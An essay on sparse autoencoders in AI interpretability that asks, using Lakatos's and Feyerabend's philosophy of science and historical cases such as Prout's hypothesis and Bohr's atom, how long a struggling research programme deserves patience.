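# How long a struggling interpretability research programme deserves patience: the case of sparse autoencoders

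## What sparse autoencoders promised and what is being judged

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rewrite the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few items from a long learned list. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a trained network produces its outputs by examining its internals. In March 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind cut back its work on SAEs after disappointing practical results, while its competitor Anthropic kept investing in them. Whether either laboratory judged well depends on how much patience a struggling line of research deserves, what the research was supposed to deliver, and how much of it a bad result for SAEs discredits.

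### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model computes a list of numbers, called activations. In some layers, each position in the list stays at zero below its own threshold, and researchers call these positions neurons. A developer can record all of these numbers, but it is hard to know what they mean.

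The natural approach is to ask what makes each neuron fire. This sometimes works in image models, where researchers have found neurons that detect curves, but it looked much harder in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a deliberately tiny language model and found a neuron that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. If most neurons are like that, an observer learns very little from knowing that one of them fired. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, the announcement that accompanied the study, called the problem a "serious roadblock".

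The explanation that persuaded much of the field was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed how this could happen in very small networks trained to squeeze five artificial concepts into two numbers and then recover them. When the concepts were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

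Concepts whose directions overlap interfere with each other. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a concept present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) on each of its neighbours. A network can filter out that much interference if few concepts are present at once, which is why it matters that concepts are rare. Two dimensions leave little room, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a layer with thousands of neurons has room for a great many concepts.

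Elhage and colleagues cautioned that they did not know how much of this carried over to real networks. The question is still open. In late 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* both argued that individual neurons are far more readable than the field had concluded.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

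If superposition is right, each list of activations is a sum of a few directions drawn from a large unknown set, and the task is to recover that set from many examples of the sums. Mathematicians had long studied this problem as dictionary learning. An SAE solves it approximately, with relatively little compute.

The SAE has two layers. The first, the encoder, takes the activations x and computes one number for every item on the learned list:

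fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

An item on the list is a latent (many papers call it a feature, a word they also use for the concept it is meant to match). The "max" turns every negative result into zero, and in a well-trained SAE nearly all the latents are at zero on any given token. The second layer, the decoder, holds a direction dᵢ for each latent, and it rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its strength, together with a constant b:

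x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts all the weights, directions and constants to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over a very large number of tokens:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, the total strength of the active latents multiplied by λ, which sets how heavily the penalty counts. The formula assumes that every direction has length 1. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) instead multiplies each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction. Without either rule, training could lower the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

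A small example shows how the two terms conflict. A layer has two neurons, whose activations on some token are (3, 4), and an SAE has three latents. Latent A has the direction (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (0.6, 0.8). Here b is zero and λ is 1.

| Description of (3, 4) | Reconstruction error | Sparsity penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 3 and B at 4 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| C at 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| C at 4.5 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

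Using A and B gives a perfect reconstruction, but so does using C alone, with a smaller penalty. If C matches a real concept in the model and the A-and-B description is an accident of arithmetic, the penalty favours the right description. But the loss is lowest when C is at 4.5, because the penalty reduces the strength of even a correctly identified latent, here by a tenth. This effect, called shrinkage, is a useful test case for deciding what a failure is evidence against.

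Real SAEs are much larger. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion sets of activations from a layer of 512 neurons, and focused on a version with 4,096 latents. Seven months later, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

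The loss does not measure what a latent means. Researchers work that out after training, by looking at the text that activates the latent and by switching it off or turning it up. One latent in the tiny model fired mostly on Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which that latent was active. When Bricken and colleagues switched it off, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. That is decent evidence for one latent, which they had chosen partly because it was easy to check. They also looked for a single metric that would show whether an SAE as a whole had worked, and reported that they had found nothing satisfactory. Much of the later disagreement comes from the lack of such a metric, since a team can keep improving the loss without learning whether the latents are the right ones.

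### What researchers hoped for, and how to check

Before anyone had trained an SAE on a large language model, Elhage and colleagues stated the original hope, which was to list every concept a network uses. A complete list would let researchers claim that "there is nothing in this model that does X", where X might be deliberate deception. It would also help with dangers that nobody had thought to look for. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the same hope as capturing "some canonical set of true concepts inside the model" when they explained their team's change of course in March 2025. The concepts need to be crisp and the list complete. A list that leaves out even a small fraction of the concepts cannot support a claim that something is absent, because the missing fraction may be where the deception is.

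Bricken and colleagues also had smaller hopes. They wrote that a good decomposition would let people monitor a model for a chosen latent, change its behaviour predictably by adjusting one, or show that it had used a particular property of the text in producing an answer. These uses need only some good latents, so SAEs could serve them while getting hardly any closer to the complete list. Templeton and colleagues found latents connected with flattery, deception, power-seeking and security flaws in code, but warned readers against making much of this, since a model may represent lies without telling any.

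One way to test whether SAEs are useful is to give them a downstream task, which Smith and colleagues define as a task that can be described without mentioning interpretability. Detecting harmful requests is an example, because one can count how many a system catches without having any view about latents. The result then needs a baseline, which is a simpler method, or one that uses less computing power, that the SAE has to beat. An SAE that catches 90% of harmful requests is impressive if the best simple method catches 60%, but a waste of computing power if that method catches 99%.

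The usual baseline for jobs like this is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one property from a model's activations and takes little computation to fit. Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, explains the idea with an imaginary model of three neurons. A researcher gives it many texts about cats and averages the activations to get the cat direction, (0.8, 0, 0.35). When new activations point in roughly the same direction, the model is probably processing something about cats. In practice, researchers often fit the direction from labelled examples, choosing weights w and a constant c so that w · x + c is positive when the activations x come from text about cats and negative when they don't.

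*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many organisations, distinguishes reverse engineering, which breaks a network into parts and then asks what each part does, from concept-based interpretability, which starts with a concept and looks for the part that corresponds to it. SAEs belong to reverse engineering and probes to the concept-based approach. A probe can find only concepts that someone has thought to label, whereas an SAE needs no labels and might find a concept nobody had in mind. Comparing the two on a concept named in advance therefore favours the probe, so an SAE's loss in such a test should be interpreted with care, though not ignored.

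Comparisons also depend on how good the baseline is. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes SAE classifiers that did well against classifiers given only the last token's activations. In a separate study, stronger baselines that used the whole text reduced the SAEs' apparent advantage. The survey also points out that usefulness is only one kind of success. A latent can be good for steering a model and still give a false picture of how the unmodified model works.

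The main events, in order:

- In October 2023 Bricken and colleagues published the SAE for the 512-neuron layer and argued that its latents were much easier to interpret than the neurons.
- In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues showed that the method ran on a commercial model.
- In March 2025 Smith and colleagues reported that SAEs had lost to linear probes at detecting harmful intent, and that their team was giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority.
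- In December 2025 Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* set out a wider change, from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working on chosen safety problems and measuring progress on tasks that today's models make possible.

### Four things a verdict could be about

"SAEs have failed" can be a claim about an algorithm, a family of methods, a research goal or a whole field. Each claim needs different evidence, and people easily shift from one to another.

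The SAE algorithm is one method of dictionary learning, with a one-step encoder and a penalty on the total strength of feature activations. Its developers were not especially attached to it. Bricken and colleagues called it a weak dictionary-learning algorithm, but used it because it could handle billions of examples and because a more powerful method might extract structure from the model's activations that the model itself cannot use.

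SAEs are one kind of dictionary learning. Others include transcoders, which predict the output of one component of a model from its input, and crosscoders, which can cover several layers at once. All of these methods assume that concepts are directions and that few are active at a time. Sharkey and colleagues raise objections that apply to the whole family. They object, for instance, that a list of separate directions leaves out how the directions are arranged relative to one another, and that it describes a model's activations but not the mechanisms that compute them. Adjusting the SAE's sparsity penalty would not answer either objection.

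Ambitious reverse-engineering aims to understand a network more or less completely, and dictionary learning is one way to pursue this. Elhage and colleagues had suggested others, including training models without superposition. Anthropic's researchers tried that and gave it up, though they kept the larger goal. Even when they trained models in which only one neuron could fire at a time, which rules out superposition, the neurons were still polysemantic, because a neuron that covered two concepts vaguely could give a lower training loss than one that covered a single concept precisely.

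Interpretability as a whole includes much work that never aimed at complete understanding, such as linear probes. When a probe outperforms an SAE, one interpretability method has outperformed another, so it would be odd to count the result as a failure of the field. In its statement of December 2025, Google DeepMind keeps these levels separate. It rates SAEs as powerful for discovering unexpected things inside a model but not useful enough to justify the effort the field had put into them, and says that dictionary learning has made at best limited progress towards reverse-engineering. It calls ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several, and wants interpretability researchers to do more work on safety, using whatever methods suit the problem.

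Shrinkage is evidence against the algorithm, but not against dictionary learning, and still less against reverse-engineering or the field. In the example above, the SAE identified latent C correctly but gave its strength as 4.5 instead of 5. A monitoring system that raised an alarm only at 4.8 would miss this case. That would be a real failure, but one caused by the penalty. Lamsiyah and colleagues list several designs that change this part of the algorithm. Gated SAEs separate the choice of latents from the estimate of their strength, JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent, and TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of latents for each input. A TopK SAE that keeps one latent can describe (3, 4) as C at 5, with no error. Switching to TopK here changes neither the directions nor the idea that concepts are directions.

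Few cases are this clear. In feature absorption, for example, a latent for a general property fails to fire where a more specific latent fires instead, so a latent for "begins with e" might fire on every such word except "elephant". In January 2025 Sharkey and colleagues listed absorption among the limitations of dictionary learning, as a sign that sparsity is a poor proxy for interpretability. Two months later, in the post announcing their retreat, Smith and colleagues wrote that Matryoshka SAEs seemed to fix much of the problem with a fairly small change to the loss. They also wrote that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental problem from a fixable one. If they are right, researchers often cannot say which of the four a failure counts against until someone has spent time trying to fix it.

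## What Lakatos allows a young or struggling programme

Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, tried to work out how much of that time to allow in science generally. He first gave his answer in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos 1968), then gave a longer version in his essay for *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave 1970). He was arguing against a simple reading of the philosopher Karl Popper, in which scientists propose a bold theory, test it, and drop it as soon as it fails. Lakatos thought that good scientists often keep a theory for longer than this, and that they are right to.

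### Lakatos's vocabulary

Lakatos judged research programmes rather than single theories. A research programme is a series of theories, each a revision of the one before, built on shared assumptions that he called the hard core. When a prediction fails, researchers decide to keep the core and blame something in the protective belt, the extra assumptions about instruments, starting conditions and so on that they needed to get any prediction from the core. They also have a positive heuristic, a partly worked-out plan for which of these assumptions to improve and in what order.

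The core of Newton's programme was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. Newton began with a single planet, treated as a point, circling a fixed sun. He then let the sun and the planet both move around their common centre of gravity, added more planets, and gave them size, spin and mutual attraction. He knew that the early versions were false and roughly how he would replace them, so he would have learned very little if an astronomer had refuted one.

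Lakatos used an invented example in his lectures to show how the protective belt works. A planet strays from its predicted path. A Newtonian suggests that an unseen planet is pulling on it and calculates where to look. Astronomers find nothing there, so he suggests that a cloud of dust is hiding the planet. A satellite finds no cloud, so he questions the theory behind the satellite's instruments. Each suggestion predicts something that nobody had reason to expect, even though the suggestions sound like excuses. If the satellite had found the cloud, it would have been a new discovery.

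A programme is progressive when every revision predicts something new and observation occasionally confirms one of these predictions. It is degenerating when its revisions only accommodate known problems, or when its new predictions keep failing. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s *Imre Lakatos* (2016), a prediction counts as new only if neither rival programmes nor conventional wisdom would have suggested it. Halley's use of Newton's theory to predict when a comet would return is a standard example.

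### Why a failed test is not enough

A test always involves several theories. Suppose astronomers use a radio telescope to test a theory of gravity, and the positions they record contradict it. They worked out those positions using a theory of how radio waves behave, so that theory could be wrong instead. They can deduce only that at least one of the theories involved is false. Lakatos's rule is to try replacing each theory and keep whichever replacement leads to the most confirmed new predictions. Finding out which one does can take years.

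A stricter rule would also reject nearly all science, because on Lakatos's account every theory has known counterexamples for as long as it exists. In a 1973 radio lecture, printed in Lakatos (1978), *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, he pointed out that the moon's motion contradicted Newton's theory when Newton published it, and that the physicist Kaufmann refuted relativity in the year it appeared.

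These arguments show that a failed test does not force anyone to give up a programme, but not that carrying on is wise. To argue that it can be, Lakatos relied on how slowly good programmes develop. Their early versions may describe only idealised cases, and he thought that reaching the first new facts could take decades of theoretical work. The kinetic theory of heat, which treats heat as the motion of molecules, trailed for decades behind an older theory that did without molecules. Lakatos thought it pulled ahead in 1905, when it explained why tiny particles jitter in a liquid. He concluded from cases like this that we should shelter a young, or "budding", programme for a while if it would count as progress were its powerful rival absent.

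Scientists also tend to find out late which experiments mattered. In 1881 Albert Michelson tried to measure the earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. He detected none and announced that he had refuted the theory of a stationary ether. Hendrik Lorentz then showed that Michelson had miscalculated and that the theory predicted only half the effect he had looked for. In 1887 Michelson and Edward Morley did a better experiment and again found no motion, but Lorentz reconciled this with the theory by supposing that bodies change their dimensions as they move through the ether. Physicists came to see the 1887 experiment as the great blow to the ether about twenty-five years later, when Einstein's programme had built up successes of its own, so someone deciding in 1888 whether to fund ether research could not have known how important the result would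 turn out to be.

### Prout's atomic weights: about a century

In 1815 the physician William Prout anonymously published a paper proposing that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's, because all atoms are compounds of hydrogen atoms. But chemists kept measuring chlorine's atomic weight at 35.5 times hydrogen's.

Lakatos pointed out that the figure of 35.5 contradicts Prout only if the sample is pure chlorine. Chemists believed it was because they assumed that anything that had gone through a certain list of purifying procedures must be a single element. Prout's supporters set out to overthrow the theories behind such procedures and succeeded with one substance after another, though some cases remained unresolved. In 1860 the chemist Stas gave up on the hypothesis and called it baseless. Marignac replied the same year that imperfect methods might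 still explain the discrepancies. In 1886 William Crookes correctly suggested that some atomic weights were only averages, but his theories of how to separate the ingredients were wrong.

Ernest Rutherford's school found the answer after 1910. An element can have several kinds of atom, called isotopes, which differ in mass but behave alike in chemical reactions, so the purifying procedures could never have separated them. Roughly three quarters of chlorine atoms have a mass of about 35 and the rest about 37, which gives an average of 0.75 × 35 + 0.25 × 37 = 35.5. Lakatos concluded that chemists had never had a rational reason to eliminate Prout's programme.

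Patience with Prout's programme led to better purification, which Lakatos thought worth having even if Prout had been completely wrong. Prout's idea also turned out to contain a good part of the truth, though not all of it, since a chlorine-35 atom weighs about 34.7 times as much as a hydrogen atom, not 35. But Rutherford's school found the answer in the course of a different programme, not through the century of work on Prout's, and Lakatos remarked that Prout's followers never dreamt of trying powerful centrifuges. If every chemist had followed Stas in 1860, the physicists would probably have revived the idea anyway. The case is therefore a good argument against declaring a programme dead, but a much weaker one for keeping people at work on it.

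It is also tidier than the real history. In his main text, Lakatos has Prout blaming impure samples for the awkward measurements, but he admits in a footnote that Prout denied there were any such measurements and gave chlorine's weight as exactly 36. Schindler's *Beyond footnotes* traces Lakatos's bad reputation for using history mostly to his suggestion that the actual events could go in the footnotes, but finds his broader views on the matter quite reasonable. It is safest to treat the cases as illustrations of Lakatos's rules rather than as independent evidence for them.

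### Bohr's atom: twelve years

By 1913 Rutherford had good evidence that atoms consist of electrons orbiting a nucleus. But the accepted theory of electromagnetism implied that such an atom would collapse, because an orbiting electron should radiate its energy away. Niels Bohr proposed that electrons can occupy only certain orbits, that they do not radiate while they stay in one, and that they emit light when they jump to another. He pursued this proposal even though he could not reconcile it with the accepted theory.

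It paid off quickly. For hydrogen, Bohr's theory gives the wavelength λ of the light from each jump:

1/λ = R(1/n² − 1/m²)

Here R is a constant, and the electron moves from orbit number m to orbit number n. With n = 2 the formula gives lines that physicists had known since 1885, and with n = 3 it gives a series known since 1908. It also predicts series for other values of n. By Lakatos's dates, Lyman found the series for n = 1 in 1914, Brackett the one for n = 4 in 1922 and Pfund the one for n = 5 in 1924.

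Lakatos was especially fond of an early refutation that Bohr turned around. Astronomers had seen lines in starlight that looked like hydrogen's but that Bohr's formula did not allow, and Alfred Fowler had produced such lines in a tube containing hydrogen and helium. Bohr replied that they came from helium atoms that had lost an electron. A helium nucleus has twice the charge of a hydrogen nucleus, which multiplies the right-hand side of the formula by four. For jumps that end in the fourth orbit this gives:

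4R(1/4² − 1/m²) = R(1/2² − 1/(m/2)²)

That is the hydrogen formula for n = 2 with half-numbers allowed, so the mistake was easy to make. Bohr predicted that the lines would also appear in a tube of helium and chlorine with no hydrogen, and they did. Fowler then objected that the measured wavelengths differed slightly from Bohr's predictions. Bohr answered that he had treated the nucleus as fixed for simplicity, whereas the electron and the nucleus both circle their common centre of gravity. Correcting for this motion changes the factor of 4 to about 4.0016, and Fowler conceded.

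Later repairs to Bohr's programme were worse. When a formula for the light from molecules failed, Bohr's followers replaced m² with m(m + 1) because that fitted the data. Lakatos called this "sadly ad hoc" and took such changes as a sign that the programme was degenerating. In 1924 Louis de Broglie published the first version of wave mechanics, which explained Bohr's rules and led physicists to a new fact, that electrons can behave like waves. Wave mechanics soon replaced Bohr's programme.

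By tolerating a serious flaw in Bohr's programme, physicists gained about twelve very productive years. They hardly had to wait for results, since Bohr's first new predictions succeeded within about a year. The case shows that researchers can reasonably live with such a flaw while a programme is producing results, but we can learn little from it about a programme that is not. Lakatos also picked both of his cases as "spectacularly successful" programmes, so they can't show how often struggling ones recover.

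### Can a tool be a research programme?

Lakatos died decades before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. This section extrapolates from his texts to SAEs rather than following a published interpretation.

One objection is that an SAE is an instrument, more like the chemists' purifying procedures than Prout's hypothesis, and an instrument predicts nothing on its own. A team that only wants to detect harmful requests can compare its tools on accuracy and cost and use the best one. Lakatos does not require that team to wait for the worse tool to improve.

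But SAE researchers also had a theory about how networks work, and it maps onto Lakatos's terms fairly well.

| Lakatos's term | Newton's programme | SAE research |
|---|---|---|
| Hard core | The laws of motion and gravitation | Models represent concepts as directions, and only a few are active at a time |
| Protective belt | The number, size and shape of the planets; theories of the instruments | The sparsity penalty, the one-step encoder, the number of latents, the methods for interpreting them |
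| Positive heuristic | Start with one point-like planet, then add size, spin and mutual attraction | Start with a tiny model and a weak algorithm, then try bigger models, better sparsity rules and several layers at once |

The right-hand column is a reconstruction, and others might draw the lines differently. Allan (2016), in *Imre Lakatos*, complains that it is hard to identify the core and heuristic of real programmes without arbitrary choices, and notes that Lakatos admitted one can do it only with hindsight. Lakatos also distinguished a research programme from patched-up trial and error, in which successive fixes may even make correct predictions but no plan connects them. Some SAE work looks like that, because Gated, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs are all attempts to improve the same part of the algorithm. But Elhage and colleagues had described the core, and named several ways to recover the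 concepts, about a year before Bricken and colleagues published their SAE.

On balance, dictionary learning combined with the superposition hypothesis is close enough to a research programme for Lakatos's conditions to apply. The SAE algorithm is part of the programme's protective belt, so researchers could replace the algorithm without giving up the programme.

### What Lakatos asks in return

**The programme must make new predictions, and some of them must be confirmed.** Bohr's correction for the moving nucleus followed from mechanics he already accepted, and it gave a precise number that measurement could have contradicted, whereas his followers took m(m + 1) from the data it was supposed to explain. A TopK SAE avoids shrinkage, but if that is all it does, it is more like the m(m + 1) repair. It would be more like Bohr's correction if it also led researchers to make a new prediction that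 experiments then confirmed. For instance, they might predict that the corrected strengths would let them calculate how much a model's behaviour changes when they turn a latent up.

By March 2025 SAE research had made some successful predictions. If the programme's core was true of language models in general, a method that worked on a tiny model ought to work on a commercial one too. It could easily have failed there, but it produced readable latents. Switching off the Arabic latent also had the expected effect. These are modest results, and the first depends on researchers' judgement of what is readable. Latents did badly as monitors when Smith and colleagues tested them. Still, Lakatos asked for only intermittent confirmation, and a young programme with this record narrowly meets that condition.

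Lakatos let researchers put anomalies aside but expected them to keep an honest record of them. In Lakatos and Musgrave's volume, he wrote that ad hoc repairs do no harm as long as people clearly see them as problems and not as solutions. He was scathing about Bohr's later work because he thought Bohr had stopped treating inconsistency as a problem and presented it as a feature of nature. SAE researchers have done well on this condition, since they themselves reported the dead latents, the lack of a good measure of success and the results in which linear probes outperformed SAEs.

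For Lakatos, one programme supersedes another when it explains the other's successes and also predicts new facts. The linear probe that beat SAEs does not meet this standard, because it does not explain why a method without labels finds readable concepts. Judging whether some other method could replace SAEs would take a wider comparison. Lakatos also argues against abandoning a young programme that would count as progress if its rival did not exist. Without probes, a method that could pick out harmful requests using concepts nobody had labelled would look like progress.

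None of this means that researchers must stay with a programme until a better rival turns up. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry questions whether Lakatos thought they must, since his remarks on Marxism suggest that people may abandon a badly degenerating programme without a replacement. Lakatos also observed that after setbacks most scientists shelve a programme and join others where success comes more easily. He added that only a naive falsificationist would conclude from this that the programme was finished. We therefore can't tell whether SAEs were still a viable programme from the fact that Google DeepMind's team moved on or that Anthropic's researchers stayed.

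### Were eighteen months enough?

About seventeen months passed between Bricken and colleagues' paper in October 2023 and DeepMind's announcement in March 2025. Lakatos never said how long a programme stays young, which is why his friend and critic Paul Feyerabend objected that his leniency has no end, but his examples give a sense of scale. Bohr needed about a year for his first new success. Enrico Fermi published his theory of the neutrino, a particle that nobody had detected, in 1933 and 1934, and Lakatos could find no serious sign of progress in it by 1936. Physicists detected the particle in 1956. The kinetic theory of heat took decades, and Prout's hypothesis took a century. Seventeen months is longer than Bohr needed but short compared with the other cases, and counting from Elhage and colleagues' paper of 2022 adds only about a year.

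Besides a programme's age, it matters whether its researchers could foresee its failures, as they mostly can when it is young. Bricken and colleagues had called their algorithm weak from the start, so missing or distorted concepts should not have surprised anyone. Losing to a simple probe was less foreseeable, because monitoring was one of the nearer-term uses they had hoped for. In March 2025, SAE research was still a budding programme as an attempt to find out which concepts a model uses, but it was already fair to test it in practice as a way of building detectors. Lakatos's argument for protecting young programmes does not cover a product that fails such a test.

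Money complicates the comparison with older science. Lakatos judged programmes by their predictions and did not consider their costs. But if patience is meant to give researchers chances to repair the protective belt, it makes sense to count those chances as well as the months. Ten teams working for eighteen months put in fifteen team-years, and they can train many SAEs in that time. On this view, a popular, well-funded programme is due fewer months of patience than a chemist working alone.

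That only works for problems that more attempts can solve. A thousand extra chemists purifying chlorine in 1870 would only have measured its atomic weight of 35.5 more precisely. Ten teams that share an assumption are also likely to overlook the same things. Lakatos once imagined that "too much government money" had paid people to record every spectral line before anyone had a theory of them. A later theorist could explain the lines but no longer predict them, and would have to prove the theory's worth some other way. Lakatos thought this unlikely in practice, but it suggests that money can make new predictions harder to find.

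A heavily funded programme should therefore get less time to fix faults that researchers already know how to attack, such as a bad sparsity penalty, but almost as much time as any other programme to fix a fault that needs a new idea. If many well-equipped teams have tried and failed to fix the same fault, it probably needs a new idea. A funder then has good reason to pay for fewer attempts of the same kind, even while agreeing with Lakatos that the programme is still viable.

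## Feyerabend's objection that patience has no natural end

Paul Feyerabend (1924–1994), an Austrian-born philosopher who taught at Berkeley, thought that a scientist could accept everything Lakatos wrote about patience and still not know when to give up on a research programme. He made this objection in "Consolations for the Specialist", his essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's 1970 volume, and developed it in *Against Method* (1975). Feyerabend recalls in the book that Lakatos cornered him at a party in 1970, urged him to write down his strange ideas, and promised to write a reply to be published with them. Lakatos died in 1974 before writing it, so other philosophers have had to supply many of the answers.

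### The dilemma

Lakatos held that a degenerating programme can recover, so a researcher who learns that a programme has been degenerating for two years still doesn't know whether to leave it. Feyerabend argued that Lakatos's standards can guide a decision only if someone adds a time limit.

Without a time limit, Lakatos's standards forbid nothing, and Feyerabend called such standards a "verbal ornament". A researcher whose programme has predicted nothing new for fifty years can say that it will still recover, and Lakatos has no grounds for ruling this out. But a limit of two years might end a programme that would have recovered a month later. Feyerabend asked, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Lakatos had spared theories after their first failed test because more work might improve them, and that reason still applies when the two years are up.

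Feyerabend's argument about time limits proves less than it seems to. Any limit could end a research programme shortly before it would have succeeded, but continuing takes money and people. Lakatos had no answer to "why not a little longer?" because he left these out of his account. A laboratory that considers them can have a good reason to stop, and can fix its terms in advance, even if it can't show that month 24 is a better choice than month 25. Feyerabend was still right that nobody can determine the limit from the programme's scientific record.

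People often sum up Feyerabend's own position as "anything goes". As the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on Lakatos explains, he meant that any rule strict enough to exclude bad science would also have excluded some of the best, including some of Galileo's work. He denied that the phrase was a principle of his and called it the "terrified exclamation" of a rationalist who looks closely at history.

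### A recovery that Lakatos did not expect

The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry describes an awkward example from Lakatos's own circle. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, compared two research programmes that explained differences between groups' average intelligence test scores, one by environment and the other by heredity. He judged that the environmental programme was degenerating. In 1987 James Flynn reported that average scores had risen enormously from one generation to the next in fourteen nations. The higher-scoring groups were the children and grandchildren of the lower-scoring ones, so heredity could not explain the gap.

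Flynn's result shows that environments can produce large differences between groups, but not that they produce every such difference, so the entry overstates it a little in calling it a spectacular vindication of the environmental programme. Still, the result was an important new fact in favour of a programme that Lakatos had helped to dismiss thirteen years earlier. A funder who had accepted Urbach's verdict and allowed the programme ten more years would have stopped three years too soon. But Flynn was a political scientist who worked from existing test records. His discovery is evidence that a programme can recover, but weaker evidence that a funder can bring about the recovery by paying the people already in it.

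We should expect to see few recoveries if scientists and funders usually abandon programmes that are doing badly. *For and Against Method*, a collection of Lakatos's and Feyerabend's lectures and letters, opens with an imaginary dialogue in which Motterlini paraphrases their published views. His Lakatos argues that nobody in the history of physics who stuck to a badly degenerating programme, when a progressive alternative was available, ever turned it round. Even if that is true, it is weak evidence that such programmes cannot recover, because we don't see what would have happened to the abandoned ones if people had kept working on them. Similarly, a hospital that withdraws treatment from every patient with a certain diagnosis will find that hardly anyone recovers, and its doctors may conclude that they were right to withdraw it.

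If every laboratory had dropped SAEs in March 2025, a lack of SAE successes in 2026 would have been almost no evidence about whether they were right to stop. Because Anthropic carried on, Google DeepMind could later learn something about its own decision. Most failing programmes may well be hopeless, so this doesn't justify funding all of them, but it does give us reason to be suspicious when someone defends early stopping on the grounds that abandoned programmes never succeeded.

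### Why Feyerabend wanted rivals kept alive

Feyerabend favoured patience. In his essay for Lakatos and Musgrave he defended a "principle of tenacity": pick the theory that promises the most fruitful results and stick to it even through considerable difficulties. One of his reasons was that experiments, as well as theories, take time to sort out. When D. C. Miller repeated Michelson and Morley's experiment, he got disturbances that nobody explained satisfactorily for about twenty-five years, and Lorentz gave up trying long before that.

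Feyerabend combined tenacity with a principle of proliferation, that scientists should develop alternatives even to a theory that seems to have no faults. The two principles support each other, because some facts count against a theory only once somebody has a rival to it. His example was Brownian motion, the jitter of particles in a liquid. The older theory of heat implied that a liquid at a uniform temperature cannot keep doing work on the particles floating in it. The jitter broke this law, but nobody could show it directly, because they would have had to measure a particle's exact path and the tiny amounts of heat it exchanged with the liquid.

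In 1905 Einstein used the rival kinetic theory to work out something easier to measure, namely how far a particle drifts. Along any one direction, the average of the squared distance x² grows in proportion to the time t:

⟨x²⟩ = 2Dt

The constant D depends on the temperature, the particle's size and the liquid's viscosity. Jean Perrin's measurements soon agreed with the formula. If physicists had dropped the kinetic theory during the decades when it was struggling, they would have lost both a good theory and their means of finding what was wrong with the older one.

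SAEs and linear probes can expose each other's faults in a similar way. Comparisons with probes have already shown that SAEs are weak detectors. Now suppose a probe meant to detect harmful requests has learned to detect rude wording instead, because most of the harmful requests in its training data happened to be rude. It would score well on similar data, so its developers might not suspect a problem. An SAE trained without labels might contain a latent for rudeness that fires on the same texts as the probe, which would give the developers a reason to check. SAEs could still be used this way even if they never became good detectors.

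This argument requires rivals to exist, but they can be small. Feyerabend accepted that most nineteenth-century physicists may have gone on solving small puzzles while a minority brought the competing theories together and caused the upheaval. A laboratory head who agreed with him could therefore keep two people on SAEs, or none if another laboratory was doing the work. Proliferation also favours ideas that nobody has tried. If the number of staff is fixed, anyone working on an old rival can't start a new one, and Feyerabend doesn't say how to choose between them.

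Feyerabend also argued that people develop more fully when they can follow their own inclinations and defend unpopular ideas. This is a good argument against forbidding research, but a much weaker one against an employer who declines to pay for it.

### Lakatos's reply: honesty, and no money

Lakatos answered the 1970 version of the objection in a note to a 1971 essay, reprinted in Lakatos (1978). He accuses Feyerabend of confusing the appraisal of a programme with advice about what to do. His standards are for judging how well a programme has done so far, and they don't require anyone to leave it. He thought it rational to play a risky game but irrational "to deceive oneself about the risk", so a scientist may rationally stick to a degenerating programme until a rival overtakes it, and even afterwards, but must not deny its poor public record.

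He then added that this gives people less licence than it might appear to, because they can mostly stick to such a programme only in private. Journal editors should refuse their papers, which will usually contain reassertions of the old position or ad hoc adjustments, and research foundations should refuse them money. He accepted that these decisions would not be mechanical and would need common sense, much as a jury's verdict does after a judge has directed it. He also wanted a right of appeal, so that people could criticise how a standard had been applied and, if necessary, the standard itself.

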